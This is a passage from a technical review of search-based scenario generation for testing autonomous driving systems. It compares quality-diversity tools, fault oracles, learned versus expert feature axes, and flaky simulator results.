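Chen and colleagues also ran AV-Fuzzer on Apollo 7.0, using two other vehicles and a road from the San Francisco map. They counted an average of 302 collisions in 1,600 simulations and attributed them to the ego vehicle, but they give no formal rule for fault in their description of the experiment. The two studies used different versions of AV-Fuzzer, so the collisions may have differed, but the gap between 0 and 302 probably comes mostly from the oracle.

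Neither count is clearly right. Huai and colleagues exclude every collision during another vehicle's lane change, even if a careful driver would have had time to brake. Their rule would discard many of the late reactions to cut-ins that Li and colleagues considered a defect in Apollo.

### CaDRE: a grid of collisions

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *CaDRE*, brought quality-diversity search to traffic. They describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, to use it for safety-critical driving scenarios, although DeepHyperion had used MAP-Elites for lane keeping in 2021. CaDRE starts from 15 seconds of real traffic in the nuPlan dataset and changes the path of one vehicle near the ego vehicle:

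1. It calculates the acceleration and steering that would have produced the vehicle's recorded path.
2. It adds a change to both at every time step, up to 2 m/s² for acceleration and 22.5° for steering.
3. It computes the vehicle's new path from the same starting point.
4. It simulates the scenario with an ego vehicle that reacts to others.
5. It places the result in a grid and keeps the best scenario in each cell.

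The search tries to maximise

$$f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the changed vehicle hits the ego vehicle} \\ 0 & \text{if it hits another vehicle} \\ e^{-d_{\min}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance, in metres, between the changed vehicle and the ego vehicle. A near miss at 2 metres scores 0.14 and one at 4 metres scores 0.02.

The grid has three axes and 4,000 cells. The first axis, with 10 intervals, is the average size of the steering change up to the impact. The second, with 20, is the time of the impact. The third, also with 20, is the direction of the other vehicle as seen from the ego vehicle. If there is no collision, CaDRE uses the moment when the two vehicles are closest instead of the impact.

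An engineer can use the grid to request a particular kind of scenario. In the turn across traffic, for example, one cell contains a vehicle that steers slightly off its recorded path and hits the ego vehicle's right side, and another contains a vehicle that overtakes and hits the ego vehicle's left side.

### Restarting next to empty cells

CaDRE searches with a modified version of CMA-ME. The original restarts from a randomly chosen elite when a batch adds nothing to the archive, and Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes simulations on parts of the grid that are already full. Their occupancy-aware restart chooses elite $i$ with probability

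$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

where $r_i$ is the share of neighbouring cells that are empty. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much this matters. With $\tau = 0.5$, an elite with 80% of its neighbours empty is 3.3 times as likely to be chosen as one with 20% empty. At a very high temperature, all elites have almost the same chance.

Mouret and Clune found no benefit from favouring elites next to empty cells in early trials of MAP-Elites. The evidence from CaDRE is mixed. Huang and colleagues tested two temperatures on five vehicles in the lane-change situation and compared the QD-scores with those of uniform restarts. The largest gain was 33%, for the vehicle with the lowest score. But averaged over the five vehicles, one temperature gave no gain, because increases for three vehicles cancelled out decreases for two, and the other gave 7%. With a single score for each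 vehicle and temperature, a 7% difference could be due to chance.

### How much of the grid CaDRE filled

The main experiment covered three situations and five vehicles in each. The baselines were random search, the optimiser CMA-ES and three reinforcement-learning methods: GOOSE, REINFORCE and SVPG. SVPG explicitly rewards varied solutions. All methods had the same number of samples. These are the average shares of cells filled:

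| Method | Turn across traffic | High-speed lane change | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14.0% | 16.2% | 18.8% |
| CMA-ES | 18.2% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| GOOSE | 27.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% |
| REINFORCE | 21.0% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| SVPG | 21.9% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| CaDRE | 56.5% | 54.1% | 54.2% |

In each situation, CaDRE filled about twice as many cells as the baseline that filled the most (103%, 104% and 87% more). Huang and colleagues report gains of 158%, 123% and 90%, but these are relative to the baseline with the best QD-score.

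Filled cells include near misses as well as collisions. Each cell with a collision adds exactly 1 to the QD-score, so the score is an upper limit on the number of such cells. CaDRE's QD-score averaged 1,884, 1,375 and 1,699 in the three situations, while the best baselines averaged 553, 472 and 731. Near misses add little unless the vehicles almost touch, so most of CaDRE's lead must come from collisions.

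As with DeepHyperion, the baselines were not designed to fill this grid, so their lower counts are unsurprising. Without the occupancy-aware restart, the average QD-score for the lane change is still 1,288, almost three times that of the best baseline. The archive and CMA-ME therefore account for most of the advantage.

### What the ego vehicle could have done

The ego vehicle in CaDRE keeps to its recorded path until another vehicle comes within 5 metres and within 45° of straight ahead, then brakes at 7 m/s² and steers away. At 36 km/h it needs about 7 metres to stop, so it will hit a stationary car that appears 5 metres ahead unless it steers clear. It does not react to vehicles approaching from the side or from behind.

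CaDRE also has no rule about fault, and one of the three features it uses to describe a failure is the direction of impact. Many of its cells must therefore contain crashes in which another vehicle hit an ego vehicle that could not respond. These crashes show how many kinds of attack the search can construct, but they are not evidence of faults in a real driving system.

None of the three axes records what the ego vehicle did wrong, either. Two crashes from the same direction, one second apart, can occupy different cells even if the same missing reaction caused both. CaDRE treats the ego vehicle as a black box, so researchers could test the method better by connecting it to Apollo and adding a fault rule.

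### Searching for conflicts before collisions

Chen and colleagues found that most collisions in 100 consecutive simulations with AV-Fuzzer were of the same type, because the search kept creating new scenarios from the few in which vehicles had come very close. Their own tool first looks for conflicts, a more common situation in which two vehicles reach the same place within 3 seconds of each other.

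In the first stage, a genetic algorithm maximises the number of conflicts involving the ego vehicle. If another car reaches a shared place between 3 and 15 seconds before or after the ego vehicle, the tool changes that car's speed by 1 metre per second to bring the two arrivals closer together. After five rounds, it passes the scenario with the most conflicts to the second stage, which maximises

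$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3 - \Delta t_i) + (3 - \Delta t_{\min})$$

where $\Delta t_i$ is the time gap in conflict $i$, in seconds. With gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, $F$ is about 4.3. The second stage picks one conflict at a time and makes the other car brake or accelerate just before it. Different conflicts in the same scenario can therefore lead to different collisions.

The researchers sorted the collisions into types by eye, using the vehicles' trajectories and actions. They compared the tool with AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, a genetic search that combines single actions into typical manoeuvres. They also tested two reduced versions of their own tool. These are averages for 1,600 simulations on a straight road:

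| Search | Collisions | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 310 | 11 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 |
| Second stage only, with random mutations | 123 | 4 |

The new tool and AV-Fuzzer caused almost the same number of collisions, so the totals reveal little about how the tools differ. The reduced versions are stronger evidence for the method because they isolate its parts. Removing the search for conflicts lost four types, and replacing the targeted mutations lost three more. The lead over MOSAT is less certain. Each tool ran only three times, the new tool's results ranged from nine to twelve types, and defining the types slightly differently could change the gap of two.

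### Pushing vehicles apart

Liang and colleagues measure the variety of their failures by distance and do not count how many kinds there are. Their tool, PtoP, sets the starting positions of 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and another program controls their movement during the simulation.

PtoP uses Stein Variational Gradient Descent (SVGD), which moves a set of points, called particles, towards promising regions while keeping them apart. In each step, particle $x_i$ moves by an amount proportional to

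$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[k(x_j, x_i)\,\tau\,\nabla h(x_j) + \beta\,\nabla_{x_j} k(x_j, x_i)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the danger estimated by a neural network trained on earlier simulations. The function $k$ is large for particles close together and almost zero for distant ones. The first term moves a particle in the direction that increases danger for it and its neighbours. The second term pushes it away from its neighbours. The strengths of the two terms are set by $\tau$ and $\beta$.

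A particle in PtoP is the starting position and heading of one road user relative to the ego vehicle. The repulsion therefore spreads road users around the ego vehicle within one scenario but does not directly push scenarios apart. PtoP does that in a separate step before SVGD begins, when it draws several random scenarios and picks the one furthest from its nearest earlier scenario. When Liang and colleagues replaced this step with random selection, the average distance between failing scenarios fell from 0.315–0.331 to 0.292–0.301, about the same as for the rival tools.

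PtoP was compared with MOSAT and two other tools on Apollo 8.0, using four CARLA maps. Failures included collisions, crossing a solid line, running a red light and standing still without reason. PtoP caused a failure in 18% to 30% of its tests. The reported improvement of up to 27.68% is a relative gain over the weakest rival on one map, where PtoP's failure rate was 23.1% and the rival's was 18.1%. PtoP's rate was 1.9 to 4 percentage points higher than that of the best rival on each map. Eight of the twelve differences in failure rate were statistically significant. All twelve differences in average distance were significant but small, typically 0.32 against 0.29.

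Average distance can also be higher when failures are poorly spread. By the study's formula, ten failures placed evenly along a line of length 1 have an average distance of 0.37. If five are at one end and five at the other, the average rises to 0.5, although there are only two kinds of failure.

### Dynasto: sequences of events

*Dynasto* combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search. It first trains another car to provoke collisions with the ego vehicle on a two-lane highway. A genetic algorithm then varies the starting lanes, positions and speeds while replaying the actions that caused a failure. The ego vehicle still reacts to the other car, so the replayed actions can have a different outcome.

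The training rewards only collisions that the ego vehicle should have been able to avoid. If the other car cuts in, for example, it must leave at least the safe distance

$$d = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f\,t_r + d_{\min}$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the ego vehicle behind, $v_l$ is the speed of the car in front, and both can brake at $b$. The study uses 5 m/s² for $b$, a reaction time $t_r$ of 0.2 seconds and a minimum gap $d_{\min}$ of 5 metres. If the ego vehicle drives at 25 metres per second and the other car at 20, the safe distance is 32.5 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 30 metres does not count, but one after a cut-in at 35 metres can. This rule is less sweeping than scenoRITA's, because it allows some collisions that follow a lane change and excludes those in which the ego vehicle had too little room.

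With the same number of tests, Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. It converts each failure into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, links it to the most similar sequences, and looks for clusters of tightly connected failures. For each of two driving systems, this reduced about 200 failures to about 12 patterns. Dynasto also produced about 20% more clusters than a version that optimised actions and starting conditions at the same time.

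A failure's sequence of events is closer to its cause than its location is, because identical cut-ins on different parts of a highway produce the same sequence. The sequence still describes what happened in traffic rather than what went wrong in the software. The experiment used a simple two-dimensional simulator and small learned controllers, so it does not show how well the method would work on a system like Apollo.

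### Language models against evolutionary search

Three of the recent studies compare evolutionary or other search methods with tools that use a large language model. Chen and colleagues tested Legend, which turns accident reports into scenarios and then searches around them. On the full San Francisco map, Legend averaged 110 collisions of 11 types, while the conflict search averaged 178 of 13 types. Legend found its first collision after 11 simulations, and the conflict search found its first after 20. Liang and colleagues report that PtoP found 91 violations in six hours, while TARGET, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into tests, found 40.5.

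Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) got the opposite result in *Teach-to-Crash*. Their tool writes scenarios with one language model and brings in a stronger one when progress stalls. On a CARLA highway map, 91% of the tool's scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm. But PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 against 136.

In each study, the researchers' own tool outperformed the alternatives on most measures, so these results do not show which approach is better. Ghazal and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not include a search method that rewards diversity. They name two, BehAVExplor and DoFuzz, which cluster test runs or score their novelty during the search to avoid repeating earlier behaviour.

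### Six collisions and four ways of counting

Suppose a search causes six collisions on one road, and an engineer later finds the cause of each:

| Collision | Place on the road | Time of impact | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 4.8 s | Late reaction to a cut-in |
| 2 | 108 m | 5.1 s | Late reaction to a cut-in |
| 3 | 116 m | 5.4 s | Late reaction to a cut-in |
| 4 | 124 m | 7.2 s | Outdated overtaking path |
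| 5 | 300 m | 8.6 s | Late reaction to a cut-in |
| 6 | 305 m | 8.9 s | Outdated overtaking path |

A grid with one-second intervals for the time of impact has four filled cells. Collisions 1 and 2 are only 0.3 seconds apart, but they are in different cells because a cell boundary lies between them.

A distance threshold, like the one in DeepJanus's archive, gives a count of three. If a collision must be more than 10 metres from every one already counted, the engineer counts collisions 1, 3 and 5.

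Clustering by place with the same 10-metre limit gives two clusters. Collisions 1 to 4 form one of them because each is within 10 metres of the next, even though collisions 1 and 4 are 24 metres apart.

Grouping the collisions by cause also gives two groups, but they differ from the clusters. Each cluster contains collisions from both causes, so an engineer who examined only one collision from each cluster could pick collisions 1 and 5 and miss the outdated path as a cause.

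The published results vary in the same way. This table shows how many failures the researchers found for each one they counted as distinct:

| Study | What separates failures | Failures | Distinct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Trajectories and likely defects, judged by people | 59 | 5 | 12 |
| Huai and colleagues, all violations | Clusters by place, speed and other features | 5,617 | 1,146 | 5 |
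| Huai and colleagues, collisions only | Clusters by place, speed and other features | 122 | 62 | 2 |
| Chen and colleagues, straight road | Trajectories and actions, judged by people | 310 | 11 | 28 |
| *Dynasto*, per driving system | Clusters by sequence of events | About 200 | About 12 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues grouped failures into broad types and used one straight road, while Huai and colleagues separated failures by location on maps with up to 3,061 lanes. The high ratio for Chen and colleagues therefore does not mean that their tool is more repetitive than scenoRITA. Tools can be compared meaningfully only if the same people apply the same rule to all of them.

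Causes are the most useful unit for an engineer because each one needs its own repair, but a search can use only cells, distances and clusters while it runs.

### Only one tool with a feature map

CaDRE is the only one of the six search-based tools described in detail here that keeps a feature map. AV-Fuzzer and PtoP store earlier scenarios to steer the search away from them. The conflict search uses AV-Fuzzer's restarts, and scenoRITA and Dynasto group the failures they found once the search ends.

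Simulation time is a likely reason that none of these studies tested Apollo with a feature map. CaDRE, which has one, uses a lightweight simulator and an ego vehicle that follows a few rules. At AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per simulation, even one test for each of CaDRE's 4,000 cells would take ten days. A smaller grid or a surrogate model could reduce this, but none of these studies tried either with a full driving stack. Their results therefore cannot show whether a feature map would uncover more of Apollo's faults.

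## Who or what chooses the axes of the map, 2021 to 2026

A feature map keeps only the differences its axes measure. DeepHyperion's structural axes came from four researchers who looked at roads and described them. Other researchers have let a program choose the axes, first for robots and later for image classifiers.

### One cell with two causes

Suppose a lane-keeping network has two faults. It turns too late into a sharp left bend after a long straight, and it loses its lane when a right bend directly follows a left one. Roads E and F both have four turns and a tightest curve of 25 metres. The car fails on E because of the first fault and on F because of the second. If the map's axes are turn count and tightest curve, both roads fall in the same cell, so the map can keep only one of them.

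If the search keeps E, it may add gentle bends to the end of that road, after the point where the car fails. The resulting roads have five, six, seven and eight turns and the same tightest curve, and each fills a new cell. The map then has five failing cells for the first fault and none for the second.

A third axis for the length of the straight before the tightest curve would separate E from F. It would also split the first fault further, because the car may fail after straights of 60, 80 and 100 metres.

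### How many cells a search can afford

Each extra axis multiplies the number of cells. At two minutes per simulation, a ten-hour run yields 300 tests. With 25 intervals per axis, and assuming that tests land in cells at random, they would spread out as follows:

| Axes | Cells | Largest share that 300 tests can fill | Expected pairs of tests sharing a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 48% | 72 |
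| 3 | 15,625 | 1.9% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 0.08% | 0.1 |

Real tests share cells more often, because mutated roads resemble their parents. But with four axes, few roads would compete, so the archive would keep almost everything and the search would hardly favour dangerous roads over harmless ones. The four-dimensional competition map of 2023 had a similar weakness as a measure of variety.

One way to limit the number of cells is to make them wider. Five intervals on each of four axes give 625 cells again, but if the radius of the tightest curve ranges from 0 to 100 metres, each interval covers 20 metres. A hairpin with a radius of 5 metres then competes for the same cell as a bend with a radius of 19 metres. An engineer with a fixed budget has to choose between dividing a few features finely and dividing more features coarsely.

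Starting with wide cells and narrowing them later does not avoid this choice. Suppose three roads differ only in their tightest curves:

| Road | Tightest curve | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 49 m | 0.6 |
| Q | 51 m | 0.3 |
| R | 53 m | 0.8 |

With cells 8 metres wide, all three roads fall in the cell from 48 to 56 metres, and only Q, the closest to failure, is kept. If the tool later narrows the cells to 2 metres, P and R could each have their own cell, but the search has already discarded them. A tool that stores every road can restore P and R, but not the roads that the search would have bred from them in the meantime.

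### AURORA: axes learned from sensor data

A program that learns its axes has to deal with this problem repeatedly, because the axes change as it learns. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) studies AURORA, a robotics algorithm that learns its axes. AURORA records raw sensor data from each trial and compresses them with an autoencoder, the kind of network that AmbieGenVAE uses for roads. The resulting code, ten numbers by default, replaces hand-made features.

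AURORA alternates between breeding new solutions and retraining the autoencoder on the data from the whole archive. After each retraining, it recalculates the code of every archived solution. It retrains after 10, 30, 60 and 100 iterations, and then at ever longer intervals.

A grid with ten axes would have far too many cells, so AURORA uses a distance threshold, as DeepJanus does. A new solution enters the archive if its code is far enough from its nearest neighbour's, or if it performs well enough to replace a similar solution. Since the codes have no fixed scale, the algorithm adjusts the threshold $d$ to keep the archive near a chosen size:

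$$d \leftarrow d\,\bigl(1 + K(|C| - N)\bigr)$$

Here $|C|$ is the current size of the archive, $N$ is the target size and $K$ sets the strength of the correction. If the archive holds 1,000 solutions too many and $K$ is 0.00001, the threshold rises by 1%. AURORA regularly empties the archive and adds the solutions back under the new threshold, losing some each time. When Grillotti and Cully did this every 500 iterations instead of every ten, the threshold rose too far between updates, and the archive covered significantly fewer behaviours.

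In one of their three tasks, a simulated robot arm pushed a puck around a table with walls. The hand-made axes were the two coordinates of the puck's final position, so two very different paths to the same place counted as the same behaviour. AURORA received the whole path as 50 positions. It covered the final positions about as well as the hand-made version and found significantly more varied paths to them, but its solutions used more energy, so the hand-made version did better on fitness.

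In another task, a six-legged robot had to reach different places. Using an overhead image as its data, AURORA found ways in some runs to roll the robot onto its back, a difference that the hand-made axes did not measure. AURORA covered more final orientations than the hand-made version when its code had more than two numbers. A code of two numbers, the most that fits on a flat map, captured fewer of these differences.

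*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also compared AURORA with MAP-Elites on hand-made features and reports that AURORA's learned axes caused only a very small loss of performance. Learned axes can therefore work well in robotics, where simulations take little enough compute to fill archives of 5,000 to 10,000 solutions. An autoencoder trained on 300 drives would have much less data.

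### Evolving the axes themselves

AURORA learns the axes that best describe its data, whether or not they help with the engineer's task. Bossens and Tarapore (2021), in *On the Use of Feature-Maps and Parameter Control for Improved Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution*, instead searched for axes that make the finished archive useful. Their archive held movements for an eight-joint robot arm, and they judged it by whether it still contained suitable movements after damage to the arm.

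The method runs one evolutionary search inside another. The outer search, which uses CMA-ES, generates several ways of turning a long list of basic features into a few axes. For each candidate, the algorithm fills a map from a database of earlier solutions, runs MAP-Elites on it for a while, and scores the resulting archive. The outer search then uses the best-scoring candidates to generate the next round.

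Bossens and Tarapore compared three ways of making axes from the list of features. Selecting individual features scored three times as high as using weighted sums, and combining features with a small neural network scored 15 times as high as using weighted sums. Selected features keep their names and meanings, unlike the network's outputs, but in this experiment they scored only a fifth as high.

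This approach would be hard to apply to driving. The database held about five million solutions, and simulating that many drives at three minutes each would take more than 28 years. The approach would also need a score for the whole archive, and the obvious one, the number of separate faults found, is unknown during a search. Saving many basic features of every drive would be easy to adopt, though, and would let engineers sort the same drives into new maps later without simulating them again.

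### DeepTheia: axes from inside a neural network

Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2026) applied learned axes to software testing in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*. Their tool, DeepTheia, tests image classifiers. They have not tested it on driving, which they name as future work.

DeepTheia uses the fact that an image network has to extract features to do its job. It places an image on the map in three steps:

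1. It feeds the image to a network and records the output of one of the last layers before the classification. The network can be the one under test or a general-purpose one, VGG16. For a photo of 224 × 224 pixels, VGG16's last pooling layer gives 25,088 numbers.
2. It reduces these numbers to two by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most.
3. It scales the two numbers and rounds them down to get a cell, as DeepHyperion does.

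If $h$ is the list of numbers for an image and $\bar{h}$ is the average list over the training images of the same class, the image's position on axis $i$ is

$$z_i = v_i \cdot (h - \bar{h})$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of greatest variation and $v_2$ the direction of greatest remaining variation. DeepTheia calculates these directions once, before the search, so its axes stay fixed and it avoids AURORA's repeated updates. But the directions in which images vary most are not necessarily those that matter for failures.

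The rest of the search is MAP-Elites, with a fitness that falls below zero when the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one. For handwritten digits, DeepTheia mutates an image by moving the points that define its outline. Photos have no such outline, so it uses a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise step by step. The model produces a variation from the parent photo and a text prompt such as "A photo of pizza". Zohdinasab and colleagues first trained the model further on photos of the relevant class.

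The prompt is meant to ensure that the new photo still shows a pizza. If it doesn't, the classifier may be right to give another label, in which case the failure is false. Moving a road's control points carries less of this risk, because a program can check whether the new road is valid.

### Learned axes against expert axes

The study compared DeepTheia with DeepHyperion-CS on images of the digit 5, using the same mutation method, 25 intervals per axis and ten one-hour runs. To judge the axes, Zohdinasab and colleagues measured how well each map separated failures from correct results. If a share $p$ of the images in a cell cause failures, the cell's impurity is

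$$1 - \bigl(p^2 + (1-p)^2\bigr)$$

A cell with eight failures and two correct results has an impurity of 0.32. The value is 0 if all results are the same and 0.5 if half are failures. These are the averages over all filled cells:

| Axes | Filled cells | Impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: discontinuity and boldness | 269.2 | 0.070 |
| Expert: rotation and boldness | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| Expert: rotation and discontinuity | 279.2 | 0.083 |
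| Learned: accurate network under test | 262.5 | 0.028 |
| Learned: less accurate network under test | 357.1 | 0.169 |
| Learned: VGG16 | 346.3 | 0.052 |

The table supports a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that DeepTheia outperforms the expert features. The accurate network's axes had an impurity of 0.028, only slightly lower than the best expert pair's 0.031. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, although the study calls it significant and large. VGG16's axes had an impurity of 0.052, about three standard deviations above the best expert pair's. If these figures are right, the best expert axes separated failures better than VGG16's did, yet the study calls the two comparable.

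Impurity also favours axes that resemble the fitness. A layer just before classification contains most of what the network uses to choose a label, so its output should differ between right and wrong answers. Mean lateral position had the same problem on the driving maps. Low impurity also does not mean that the failures in a cell share a cause.

The less accurate network filled the most cells but had by far the highest impurity. Zohdinasab and colleagues explain that its poor features scattered similar images across the map, and they warn against judging a map by the number of filled cells alone. Some of the impurity probably comes from the network's errors, because it misclassified about 12% of ordinary test images, and even random sorting gives low impurity when failures are rare.

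About 40% of the filled cells on DeepTheia's photo maps contained a single image, so their impurity was 0 by definition. This share would probably be higher on a map of a few hundred drives, making impurity nearly useless for a typical driving search.

The photos of pizzas and teddy bears had no expert features to compare with. VGG16's axes had lower impurity than those of the network under test, both for pizzas (0.011 against 0.021) and for teddy bears (0.047 against 0.061). Engineers can therefore get usable axes without a good network of their own. A fixed external network also keeps the axes the same when they retrain the system under test.

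### What people saw in the learned cells

DeepTheia's axes have no names, so Zohdinasab and colleagues tested whether the cells made sense to people. They showed online workers two groups of four images, one group from a single cell and the other from cells far apart on the map, and asked which group's images were more similar, or whether there was no difference. In 40 responses for digits and 40 for photos, workers chose the group from a single cell 78.25% of the time for both. They chose the mixed group 4% of the time for digits and 8.75% for photos.

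The study describes this as grouping failures in an understandable way in over 78% of cases. But workers were asked only whether the images looked alike, not why the classifier had failed. The mixed images came from cells at least nine steps apart, which made the choice easier than if they had come from neighbouring cells. The result supports the claim that DeepTheia's cells contain similar images, but it does not show that people can explain a failure by looking at its cell.

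### Feature maps compared with heat maps

In an earlier experiment, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) asked people about causes directly. *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* compares expert features with two kinds of heat map, which highlight the pixels or words that influenced a network most. Integrated Gradients calculates this influence from inside the network. LIME alters parts of the input and measures how the output changes.

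Software engineering researchers filled in 48 questionnaires, 29 about misread digits and 19 about misjudged film reviews, with ten failures in each. For every failure, they could select any explanations that seemed plausible, or none:

| Explanation | Selected for digits | Selected for film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
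| None | 37% | 13% |

Across both tasks, participants rejected every explanation in 28% of cases. For one misread 5, Integrated Gradients highlighted the pixels that made the top of the digit look like the closed loop of a 9. Of the 29 participants, 23 selected that explanation and only five selected the expert features (boldness, discontinuity and rotation), none of which measures whether a loop looks closed.

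The questionnaire tested feature maps only in part, because participants saw the feature values of one failure at a time. They could not see whether failures clustered in one region of a map, and showing such clusters is the main reason to draw a map. Participants also judged only whether an explanation was plausible, not whether it was correct.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also grouped 250 failures from each task, once by map cell and once by the similarity of their heat maps. They used five intervals per feature instead of 25 so that both methods would produce about the same number of groups. Agreement averaged about 0.65, where 1 means that every group from one method fits inside a group from the other. Where the methods disagreed, the experiment could not show which was right because it had no record of the failures' true causes.

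Clustering can also replace the map. The tool HUDD groups failures by their heat maps, and SAFE by features from a pre-trained network. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) evaluated such methods on six image networks, two of them from IEE, the company that had also supplied SafeDrive. These methods group existing failures, so they don't guide a search towards new kinds of failure. They also examine a network on its own, without a car that moves in response to its output.

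### Readable axes or learned ones

Engineers can argue about an axis that has a name, rule out part of it as unrealistic, or point DeepAtash at the part they care about. They can't do any of this with an axis that is a weighted sum of 25,088 numbers, at least until someone has looked at many of the tests along it.

The main argument for learned axes is that they save labour. Zohdinasab writes in her thesis that expert involvement makes features easier to interpret but limits where the method can be used. The saving is small for empty roads, because people can rate enough of them within a day. Traffic scenes and camera images are harder to describe with a few measurements, so learned axes are more useful there. Learned axes might also reveal a difference that nobody thought to name, as AURORA did with the paths of the puck.

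Engineers could combine the two approaches by searching on readable axes, saving the recording of every failed drive, and then grouping those drives by learned features. If one cell contained several groups, engineers could replay a drive from each and decide whether the map needs another axis. None of these studies tried this on driving, so its value there is unknown.

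## Whether simulated failures would happen on real roads, 2020 to 2026

A test generator reports a failure when a car crashes or leaves its lane once in one simulator. Before repairing anything, an engineer needs to know whether the car would fail again in the same test, in another simulator and on a physical road. The engineer also needs to know whether the situation could occur in real traffic and whether a good driver could have avoided the crash.

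### One test, ten runs

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each of their random tests ten times. They call a test flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others. They fixed every random seed they could and made the simulators wait for the driving system at each step. These are the shares of flaky tests under two requirements:

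| Driving system | Tests | Keeping the lane | Keeping a distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's autopilot, with traffic | 1,000 | 6% | 7% |
| Pylot in CARLA, with traffic | 1,000 | 1% | 6% |
| Transfuser in CARLA, with traffic | 100 | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG.AI, with traffic | 1,000 | 67% | 74% |
| BeamNG.AI on competition roads | 1,000 | 1% | – |

Pylot has separate modules, while Transfuser is a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Amini and colleagues suggest that a single network reacts more strongly to tiny differences between images, and that Pylot's conventional controller smooths out such errors. The rates for BeamNG.AI in traffic may be high simply because the researchers had no way to keep the models of the other vehicles the same in BeamNG, so some of the ten runs may have been slightly different tests.

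The last row is reassuring for tools that generate empty roads, but the share of flaky tests is likely to be higher in an archive built by evolutionary search. The row describes random roads, and on most of those the car probably stays far from the limit between passing and failing, where a small variation cannot change the test result. An evolutionary search produces roads that bring the car close to that limit.

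The rate of flaky tests also depends on the oracle and the simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still lists physics calculations, rendering and parallel computation as sources of flakiness.

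Some researchers discard flaky tests. To see what would be lost, Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 of them. Only one, in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground, was clearly worthless as a test. In 11, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

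Rerunning tests exposes more failures but requires more simulations. With ten runs each, 66 of 1,000 tests brought Pylot too close to another vehicle at least once, compared with 19 when each test ran once. The ten runs took 10,000 simulations, and using those to run 10,000 new tests once each would have produced about 190 failures at the single-run rate.

The corresponding figures for CARLA's autopilot are 645 of 1,000 random tests failing at least once in ten runs, and 0 failures in 1,000 single runs. These cannot both be right, because the first figure implies at least 60 or so failures in 1,000 single runs.

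### How one bad run can hold a cell

Flaky tests do more damage in an archive than in a plain list of results. Suppose the car leaves its lane on road G in one run out of five, with a fitness of −0.6, and stays 0.4 metres inside the margin in the other four. A single run has a 20% chance of recording G as a failure. But a search generates many similar roads. If ten roads like G reach the same cell and each is run once, there is an 89% chance that at least one fails and the map shows a failure in that cell. The car will still drive the stored road safely in four out of five reruns.

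Suppose the search then finds road H, on which the car leaves its lane every time with a fitness of −0.3. H is the more useful test, but MAP-Elites discards it because −0.3 is worse than G's recorded −0.6. DeepHyperion-CS would also keep G, since it gives all failures the same fitness. Neither algorithm retests an elite, so G can stay in the cell until the end of the search.

Robotics researchers call this the problem of lucky solutions. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) point out in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* that luck can also put a solution in the wrong cell. On a driving map, this can happen on behavioural axes. If the car steers unusually steadily in one run, the road goes into a cell for steady driving, where it may displace a road that belongs there. Structural axes avoid this problem because a road has the same number of turns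 in every run.

### Testing the elites again

Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, compare several remedies:

- Fixed sampling tests every candidate the same number of times, 32 in their experiments, and uses the average.
- Adaptive sampling lets a newcomer replace an elite only if it is still better after as many tests as the elite has had. Each time an elite wins, the algorithm tests it again.
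- Archive sampling tests every stored solution again in each generation.
- Deep-Grid stores up to 32 candidates per cell and lets newcomers replace them even if they score worse, so a lucky result cannot stay forever.
- Extract-ME, their own method, spends a quarter of its tests on stored solutions. It takes them out of the archive, runs them again and puts them back where the new estimates place them. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, so a runner-up can take over if an elite turns out to be worse than it looked.

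Flageat and colleagues judged the archives by rebuilding them with each solution's true fitness and features, or with the median of 512 further tests where the true values were unavailable. Plain MAP-Elites was among the worst methods on these corrected archives. Extract-ME matched the best method on every task and beat all the others on a simulated four-legged robot.

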